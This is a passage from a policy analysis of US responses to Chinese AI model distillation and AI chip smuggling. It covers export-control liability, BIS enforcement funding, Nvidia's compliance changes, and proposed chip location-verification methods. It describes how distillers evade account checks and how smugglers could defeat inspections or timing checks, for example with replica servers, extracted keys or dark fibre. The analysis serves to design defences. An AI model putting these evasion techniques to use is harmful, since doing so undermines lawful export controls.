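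The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes data obtained by distillation. That is a fair criticism of how developers present costs, but buying the answers might have added very little. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, 150,000 answers would cost about $11,000. DeepSeek would have saved far more by not developing the teacher model itself.

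### A common technique, and a dispute about its importance

Distillation is a standard way to make a cheaper model, and the developer often owns both teacher and student. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and the agencies also accept it as legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts, breaches of contract and the scale of the copying.

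A Chinese embassy spokesman called the September allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusations against Chinese companies as unproven and without legal basis, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, claiming that many American companies distil Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers do build products on Chinese open models. The comparison is weak, however, because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

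The charge of a double standard is stronger on training data, because American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. This makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that nobody should train a model on material without permission, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

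US officials and people in the Chinese industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

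The amount of text involved can't settle this. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have yielded:

28.8 million × 5,000 = 144 billion tokens

That is about 1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model a lot. The best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, but nobody has published such a test.

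Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become increasingly effective. If so, the delay is indirect evidence that Z.AI relied on answers from American models enough that losing them slowed its work. It still released GLM-5.4 that month, using an existing 750-billion-parameter model and a new design. Z.AI claims the new design matches models about three or four times as large, which, if true, supports the view that engineering matters too.

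### What American developers can do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. The companies can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, but to recover damages they would have to prove who the customer was and collect from a company that may have few assets in the United States. The terms also bind only those who accepted them, so they don't cover a laboratory that gets a set of answers from someone else. Copyright is unlikely to help, since American law requires a human author.

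Account checks can prevent some of the copying. Anthropic has tightened its verification for several kinds of account and uses software to look for coordinated activity. But a copier's request for help with data analysis looks much like an ordinary user's, and the pattern becomes clear only after the model has given many answers. The copier keeps those answers even if the developer bans the account. Stricter checks also inconvenience students, small companies and researchers who have done nothing wrong.

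Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but this didn't prevent the distillation campaigns it reported in February. A country block is less reliable against dishonest customers, and answers collected elsewhere are easy to send to China.

Switching a model off is a much broader way to block distillation, but it also ends sales of the model's services. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries could use them. Freifeld reports that Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide.

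Developers can also hide a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it produces before an answer, and show customers only the result or a summary. The student models in the DeepSeek and *s1* experiments learned from full reasoning traces, so hiding them removes some of the most useful training material. But final answers, especially working code, are still useful for training, and customers often want a model to explain its answers. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to find out why a model made a mistake.

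The September advisory went further, suggesting that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The altered answers could spoil a distiller's training set, but The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. A banned customer would at least know there was a decision to appeal.

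### What Washington can do

Putting a company on the Entity List generally does not stop it from getting answers from a model on an American server. Z.AI was already on the list when, according to the September advisory, it extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that as of June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

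US Commerce Department officials also raised the issue with China at talks in Chengdu in July, warning that collecting a model's outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

Congress is considering a more targeted bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Unlike closing a company's account, sanctions could drive away its foreign customers and business partners. But they would not remove what a student model had already learned, or recall its weights if its developer had published them.

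Critics of the bill object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media. Companies write these terms themselves and can change them at any time, so a private contract could determine who faces federal sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also worry that a company could be put on the public list mainly on an American competitor's word, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

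The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop federal guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance could help smaller developers that can't afford a large security team, but it would give them no new power over a laboratory in Beijing.

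## Who is responsible for catching violations

American AI developers have to work out for themselves which customers are distilling their models. Chip sellers similarly have to screen their customers, and can face legal penalties if they do it badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a sale beforehand only if someone applies for a licence, and applications alone keep it busy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, annual licence requests for goods of all kinds doubled to 40,000 in ten years.

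The EAR therefore rely on sellers to screen their buyers, even though a seller also wants the sale.

### What makes a seller liable

A company that ships a restricted chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. But if a distributor or reseller diverts the chips, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible only if they had "knowledge" that the diversion was planned, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

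As in the remote-access rule, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, though the regulations don't set a percentage for "high". To help sellers judge, BIS publishes a list of "red flags". These include a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as AI chips ordered by a Tampa property company, a freight agent named as the final destination, and a buyer who turns down routine installation. In May 2025 BIS added red flags for data centres and cloud providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

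A seller that notices a red flag has to look into it. If it can't find an innocent explanation and sells anyway, BIS may treat the seller as having known about the violation. Refusing to look, which BIS calls "self-blinding", is no defence and may bring a heavier penalty.

A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, which generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors therefore emphasize forged leases and messages telling partners not to mention China as evidence of that knowledge. A careless compliance department can still cost a company a great deal of money without anyone going to prison.

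### One chip and five companies

Suppose that in 2024 Nvidia sold an H100 to a server builder in California. The builder sold the finished server to a distributor in Singapore, which sold it to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller sold it to a new company in Kuala Lumpur. That company then shipped it to Shenzhen, which was the only step that needed a licence.

The Kuala Lumpur company clearly broke American law, but it is the hardest of the five to punish. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition. By then the company may have no money or staff.

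The reseller dealt directly with the buyer. If the buyer had no data centre and wanted the server delivered to a freight agent, the reseller had good reason to ask questions and could be liable if it didn't.

The distributor knew only the reseller, which may have placed ordinary orders for years. BIS's guidance doesn't require a seller to verify a customer's statements when there are no red flags. So unless something suspicious reached them, Nvidia's duty ended with the builder, the builder's with the distributor, and the distributor's with the reseller. The chip could end up in Shenzhen even if all three followed the rules.

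The builder earns nothing extra by asking for the final user's name. If the user is genuine, the sale goes ahead as it would have without the question. If the answer looks suspicious, the builder has to investigate or refuse the order, and its records could later help BIS prove knowledge. The rule against self-blinding is meant to correct this incentive not to ask, but BIS would have to show that the builder avoided facts it had reason to look for, which is difficult if the distributor never gave it cause for suspicion.

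Since November 2026 the sale to Singapore would usually need a licence, so BIS itself could ask about the final user. In countries not on its list, the chain still works as it did in 2024. Following every chip isn't realistic. There are only a few large distributors, but Avellar and Grunewald describe a reseller network of many small firms around the world.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had 527 employees in September 2024, according to USAFacts, and its funding had grown by $97 million since fiscal 2013. But Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the White House budget office blocked about $20 million of BIS's money, more than a tenth of its budget. In June 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit office, advised the Commerce Department to plan its workforce further ahead.

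Export control officers check foreign buyers in person. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the agency had 12 officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Two reportedly covered all of China. BIS's outdated technology also makes it harder to spot a suspicious buyer among thousands of records.

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million, and Congress provided $235 million. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in the amount Congress provided in about five hours, at the sales rate it reported in November 2026.

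The fiscal 2027 budget request for BIS was $450 million, of which about $255 million would go to enforcement, according to Torres Trade Law. The full request would pay for 1,077 positions, about twice the number of people BIS employed in 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 40 more officers abroad, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who could advise on licences and testify in court.

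The House bill would give BIS the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The committee approved the bill, which also funds several other agencies, by 32 votes to 28 in May 2026. The Senate committee's version would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Even the lower figure would be 76 per cent more than in 2026, but the two chambers have to agree on an amount before BIS can spend the money.

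Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes BIS's case for the money because it does not mention licensing staff, outreach or guidance for exporters. The omission is serious because the system depends on sellers understanding the rules. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its workload.

More agents would also achieve little if their superiors stopped their cases. In December 2026, insiders alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations of Nvidia chip smuggling (CBS News, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators turned to the FBI instead.

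### Penalties and profits

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or ban it from exporting, which would hurt a large chip company far more than a fine. The maximum criminal penalty for wilful violations is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

In February 2026, BIS official David Peters pointed to recent multimillion-dollar fines on Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials (Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, 2026). All three companies supply the chip industry, and none of the fines was for a diverted AI chip.

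A rough calculation shows how likely a penalty has to be before a knowing sale stops paying. If the seller keeps its profit but pays the maximum when caught:

break-even chance of a penalty = profit margin ÷ 2

If BIS imposed the maximum penalty, a server builder that makes 10 per cent on each sale would lose money on average if BIS caught more than one illegal sale in 20. A company with a 75 per cent margin, roughly Nvidia's gross margin, would still make money unless BIS caught more than three in eight. If BIS settled for half the maximum penalty, it would have to catch twice as many sales.

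This calculation overstates the temptation to sell to a doubtful buyer when chips are scarce, because Nvidia loses almost nothing if it can sell the same chip to someone else. It also leaves out prison, lost licences and damage to a company's reputation. But the calculation applies only to a seller that BIS can prove had knowledge, and the expected penalty is zero for a seller that never asked and never saw a red flag.

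Several people in the smuggling cases took a much larger personal risk than their companies did. BIS could fine a company up to $1.02 billion over the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case, but so far prosecutors have charged only individuals.

### Nvidia's checks on its customers

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the newest systems weigh nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia monitor themselves. But a server's size would do little to stop a company that can ship it by freight.

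Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked these statements after the Super Micro indictment. In a March 2026 letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, they noted that Singapore was already investigating diversion when Huang spoke, and that Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen more than 3,000 per cent in a year. They feared that Nvidia's compliance processes might be "grossly inadequate". They argued that if Nvidia couldn't stop buyers in Southeast Asia from sending chips on to China, it could hardly police the chips it was licensed to sell directly in China.

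Warren then wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee in June, in a letter also released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She objected that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner, and asked what evidence the directors had received for the claim that there was no diversion. She also cited Culper Research, which alleged that China accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026. Culper is a short-seller, so it profits if Nvidia's shares fall. Its figure combines smuggling with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those sales may have been lawful.

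Megaspeed is probably the hardest customer for Nvidia to explain. The Singapore company used to be a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, and it imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. The change of business and the apparent lack of space are both reasons to ask questions. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after years of sales. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, reported in October that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

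Nvidia says it sells only to well-known partners and works with them to make sure sales comply with the rules. It has also tightened its checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia sent inspectors to customers, phoned others to see whether they were real businesses, and cut its list of approved buyers by more than half. Some of the excluded buyers may have been honest companies that couldn't meet the new standard, but a cut that large suggests the earlier checks were weak. PBS News reported that Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

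Nvidia had reorganised its compliance staff shortly before that hearing. On 17 November its board created a committee on national security and export controls, which would hear directly from the company's compliance team and hire outside experts. On 30 November Nvidia announced a new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the board. A chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence would report to the chief executive. Nvidia also said it would require foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips to use its location-checking software.

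Critics objected to the reporting lines because Huang was chief executive again, having left and returned within the month. An independent panel was still investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. The management professor John Busenbark called the compliance post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, thought it normal for a compliance officer to report to both, but said it matters which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia did not say which of them has that power. If Huang does, an officer who wants to stop a billion-dollar sale will be arguing with someone who can fire them.

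### A gap that diplomacy reopened

Checking customers is harder when the law treats a blacklisted company and its subsidiary as separate organisations. An Entity List restriction normally applies only to the organisations that BIS names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary as long as the goods don't pass to the listed company itself and no other rule requires a licence.

On 30 September 2025 BIS closed much of this gap with the Affiliates Rule. Any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies faced the same restrictions as its owners. BIS added the listed owners' stakes together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. It also applied down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the third was restricted too, even though the listed company's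 share of it was only a quarter.

The rule saved BIS from finding and naming every subsidiary, but a supplier would need to trace its customer's owners, and their owners, through foreign company records that might be incomplete or closed to outsiders.

The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in a Federal Register notice, as part of the truce over China's rare earth restrictions. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications, compared with the 40,000 it handles annually. That estimate leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying, and the rule may have had most of its effect on those sales.

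When the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extra two months. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will automatically take effect again. Listed companies know about the gap and roughly when it might close, so they have had more than a year to buy what they need or rearrange their ownership.

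The case of the Chinese server maker Inspur shows that even a working Affiliates Rule has limits. BIS listed Inspur in March 2023, but its American business, renamed Aivres, stayed off the list and kept buying Nvidia chips in California. According to Asia Times, *The New York Times* found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. BIS named six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, but not Aivres.

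Inspur reportedly held 33 per cent of Aivres by November 2025. If so, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres unless other listed companies owned at least another 17 per cent. Asia Times also describes the rule as applying to foreign companies, and Aivres is American. A lower ownership threshold would catch more arrangements like this one, but also companies that a listed investor doesn't control.

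The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because a foreign buyer whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for those even if it isn't listed. The gap it leaves is more useful for goods below the chip thresholds, such as some parts for chipmaking machines, and for listed companies outside China.

### Proposed repairs

Congress could address the problem in the Kuala Lumpur example by making sellers liable if their chips reach a forbidden user, even if they did not know. On a $5 million order, a 1 per cent risk of the maximum $10 million penalty would cost the seller $100,000 on average, so the seller would have reason to spend nearly that much on checking the buyer. Banks and Warren asked for a narrower version, in which intermediaries in Southeast Asia would accept binding commitments about final users and an exporter would automatically lose its licence after a proven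 breach.

The objection is that honest companies would be punished for other people's lies. A seller might inspect a data centre, be fooled by fake servers and still be fined. Sellers would probably respond by refusing small or new customers, as Nvidia seems to have done already. Congress could make this fairer by excusing sellers that had made reasonable checks, including identifying the final user. BIS would then have to define what counts as reasonable and update that definition as smugglers learned to pass the checks.

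Rewards for whistleblowers would encourage employees to report what they already know. The smuggling cases involved warehouse workers, freight agents and office staff, any of whom could have reported a relabelled box or a false lease. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a tip that led to the Applied Materials penalty would have earned between $25 million and $76 million. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a reward scheme for export controls in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act.

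Penalties could fund the rewards, but BIS would need staff to sort good tips from mistaken or malicious ones. Rewards also work badly against a front company with no assets, since there would be no penalty money to share. And the United States can do little to protect an informant in Malaysia or China from an angry employer, or from Chinese authorities.

Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors whom BIS would approve and exporters would pay. The auditors could test whether a seller had checked its customers, and BIS could concentrate on suspicious cases. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of customer checks as moderately effective, since an auditor can confirm that a seller followed the procedure but may be deceived by the same false documents that deceived the seller.

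An auditor the exporter chooses and pays also has a reason to overlook violations, as the allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests. BIS could instead assign auditors and bar any that missed obvious fraud. Exporters would still pay the fees and would probably pass them on to customers. They would also have to write inspection rights into their contracts with foreign resellers, because American accreditation doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur.

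## Checking where chips are and who is using them

An auditor who gets into a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur still has to work out whether the right chips are there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an AI Frontiers article, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think could be working within about a year. They rate a check "high" if even a well-resourced buyer with state backing would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated evader could manage it, and "low" if someone with moderate resources could. The ratings are their own judgement and are not based on tests.

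| Check | Who does it | What it can catch | What defeats it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | | | | |
| Export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Direct sales to forbidden buyers | Forged papers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | Missing or fake servers | Very good fakes | High |
| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Servers leaving a site | Faked video | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Auditor or BIS | Missing servers | Faked video | Medium |
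| Random return requests | Auditor or BIS picks the chips, owner sends them | Chips no longer in the country | Replicas, swapped serial numbers | High |
| Delay-based check | Chipmaker runs the servers, exporter or owner starts the check | Running chips that are too far away | Stolen keys, hacked servers | High |
| **User** | | | | |
| Ownership screening | Exporter or auditor | Hidden parent companies | Incomplete company records | Medium |
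| Audit of customer checks | Auditor and BIS | Sellers that skipped their checks | Exporters that leave customers out | Medium |
| **Use** | | | | |
| Comparison with the customer's business | Auditor | Implausible declared uses | A front company in the right business | Low |
| Audit of cloud provision | Cloud provider reports, auditor or BIS reviews | Customers using too much computing power | Splitting work among providers | Medium |

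### Inspecting the data centre

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will show them round. The inspectors count the servers, check the serial numbers of a random sample and compare the results with BIS's records.

Inspectors often lack the records to tell whether chips are missing. Export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many it should still have. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for BIS, although data centres with validated end-user status do, and must report twice a year. An inspector without an inventory can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner bought.

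Since the staged Super Micro inspection, inspectors also have to consider that the servers may be replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for signs that someone has moved a label, and confirming that the machines work. For more certainty, inspectors can cryptographically verify the identity of a running chip.

Inspections are expensive and cover only the sites that inspectors know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to individual nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would have the same problem, since they can visit a data centre in Johor and find that servers are missing, but not where they went.

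An auditor can inspect a data centre more cheaply by video, either through fixed cameras or by directing an employee who carries a camera round. The main danger is that the video could be faked with AI to show a data centre that complies. On a guided tour, the auditor can make faking harder by asking the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code. Each fixed camera should be in view of another and have a cryptographic certificate that identifies it as the source of its footage.

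Checking documents is the weakest way to verify where chips are. An auditor takes a random sample of chips and follows each one through licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. This can confirm that American companies aren't selling directly to forbidden customers, but once a foreign reseller has the chips, the auditor may not be able to see the records.

### Asking for a chip back

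BIS could have owners send in some of their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. It would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS would investigate if the chip didn't arrive in time. Otherwise, staff would check it and return it.

Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a check shouldn't disrupt them much. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip during the check.

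A small number of requests can reveal a large diversion:

chance of asking for a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If a company has diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. But if it has diverted only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and it would take about 300 requests to reach 95 per cent. The number of requests needed barely depends on how many chips the company owns.

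BIS would first need a registry of who owns each chip, and resellers abroad might not cooperate. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

A smuggler could also meet the deadline by having a chip flown back, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Requiring a recognised courier would make this harder, but an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur could hand the chip to the courier. If the smuggler had already sold the chips, the buyer would have to take one out of a working server, which would be hard to arrange repeatedly.

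### Timing a chip's reply

A delay-based check estimates how far away a chip is from how quickly it replies to a message. A reference server at a known location, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the total time covers both directions:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

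A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the fastest possible reply through fibre would take:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen, because even a straight radio link would take 17 milliseconds at about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

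A slow reply shows much less about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But the chip could also be in Singapore, on a busy network or behind an indirect cable route, or its owner could have delayed the reply on purpose. The check therefore works best if the owner has to produce a quick reply. BIS can treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of smuggling.

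The chip also has to prove its identity. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The server sends a new random number each time, and the chip uses its key to produce a signature that the server can verify. A decoy doesn't have the key, and forwarding the number to the real chip in Shenzhen would add at least 26 milliseconds to the response time.

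The system fails if someone extracts the key, because an impostor in Singapore could then answer correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes protecting the key as the main security issue. An attacker who took control of a reference server could also falsify its measurements.

Another weakness, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that an adversary could use "dark fibre", private cable that carries little other traffic, to get faster replies than the ordinary internet allows. Suppose replies from Shenzhen normally take 40 milliseconds, so the operator accepts anything under 35. A chip there could pass by replying over dark fibre in 28. A limit of 26 milliseconds or less would prevent this, but correctly located chips on slow connections would fail more often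 unless they had a server nearby.

The time limit for a reply can be very short near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a chip would have to reply to a server in Hanoi within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not across the border. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions. GPS is much more precise, but it may not work inside a data centre, and about $200 of equipment is enough to fake its signals.

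The check also works only on a chip that is running and connected to a network, so it can't follow one through a port or warehouse. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly placed ordinary trackers in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The higher figure is the price of 25 eight-chip servers at $500,000 each.

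CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It concludes that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, are the best available approach and would produce useful leads. But CSET also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. It considers timed replies more robust than having chips sent in, a method whose robustness Avellar and Grunewald also rate as high. CSET has the better case, because sending in a chip shows its location only on the day it was sent, while a server can time replies every hour.

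CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, so that the company selling the chips isn't in charge of checking them.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have built a basic delay-based check for the H100. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

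Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators use it to monitor their chips' performance, and it can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines server data with communication delays.

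Nvidia plans to make foreign chip-rental companies, or "neoclouds", use this software. It said on 30 November 2026 that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if these were all B200s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the computing power that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The requirement might not apply to a front company that claims to use its chips itself rather than rent them out.

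Congress has been working on a broader requirement since May 2025, when members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act. The original text of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have security mechanisms for verifying their location. The requirement would apply before any export, reexport or in-country transfer, including resales between foreign companies. Companies would also have to report credible evidence of diversion.

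A revised text of August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year instead. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism that permits location verification, rather than "outfitted with" one. This gives companies more freedom, because regular inspections could arguably secure a chip that has no tracking software. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the bill as drafted by November 2026: facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals. If BIS accepted an attestation without further evidence, the law would add little, because smugglers already supply false certificates.

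The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Nvidia had lobbied successfully to keep a similar measure on chip exports out of the 2025 defence bill, but the Senate hearing with Jensen Huang in December 2026 strengthened support for new controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill but expected to within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

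### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to the working H100 prototypes. It also complains that trade associations are asking for the impossible by wanting proof at global scale before anyone deploys the system. The prototypes show that the timing works, but not how many false alarms a million chips on ordinary networks would produce.

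Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location reveals little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, so tracking can't replace checks on users. A location check would catch a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, but ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would pass because they are where they should be.

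Some companies worry about privacy. IAPS responds that a delay-based check lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is without letting outsiders monitor it at will. The chip's response doesn't need to include customer data or describe what the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects more data than such a check needs because it was designed to help operators manage their machines. An independent system that recorded only signatures and times would raise fewer privacy concerns.

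Any new way for a chip to communicate could also give hackers a way in. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the location software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip, and building on identity features the chip already has. That would reduce the danger, but a mistake in software that every chip must run could affect all of them at once.

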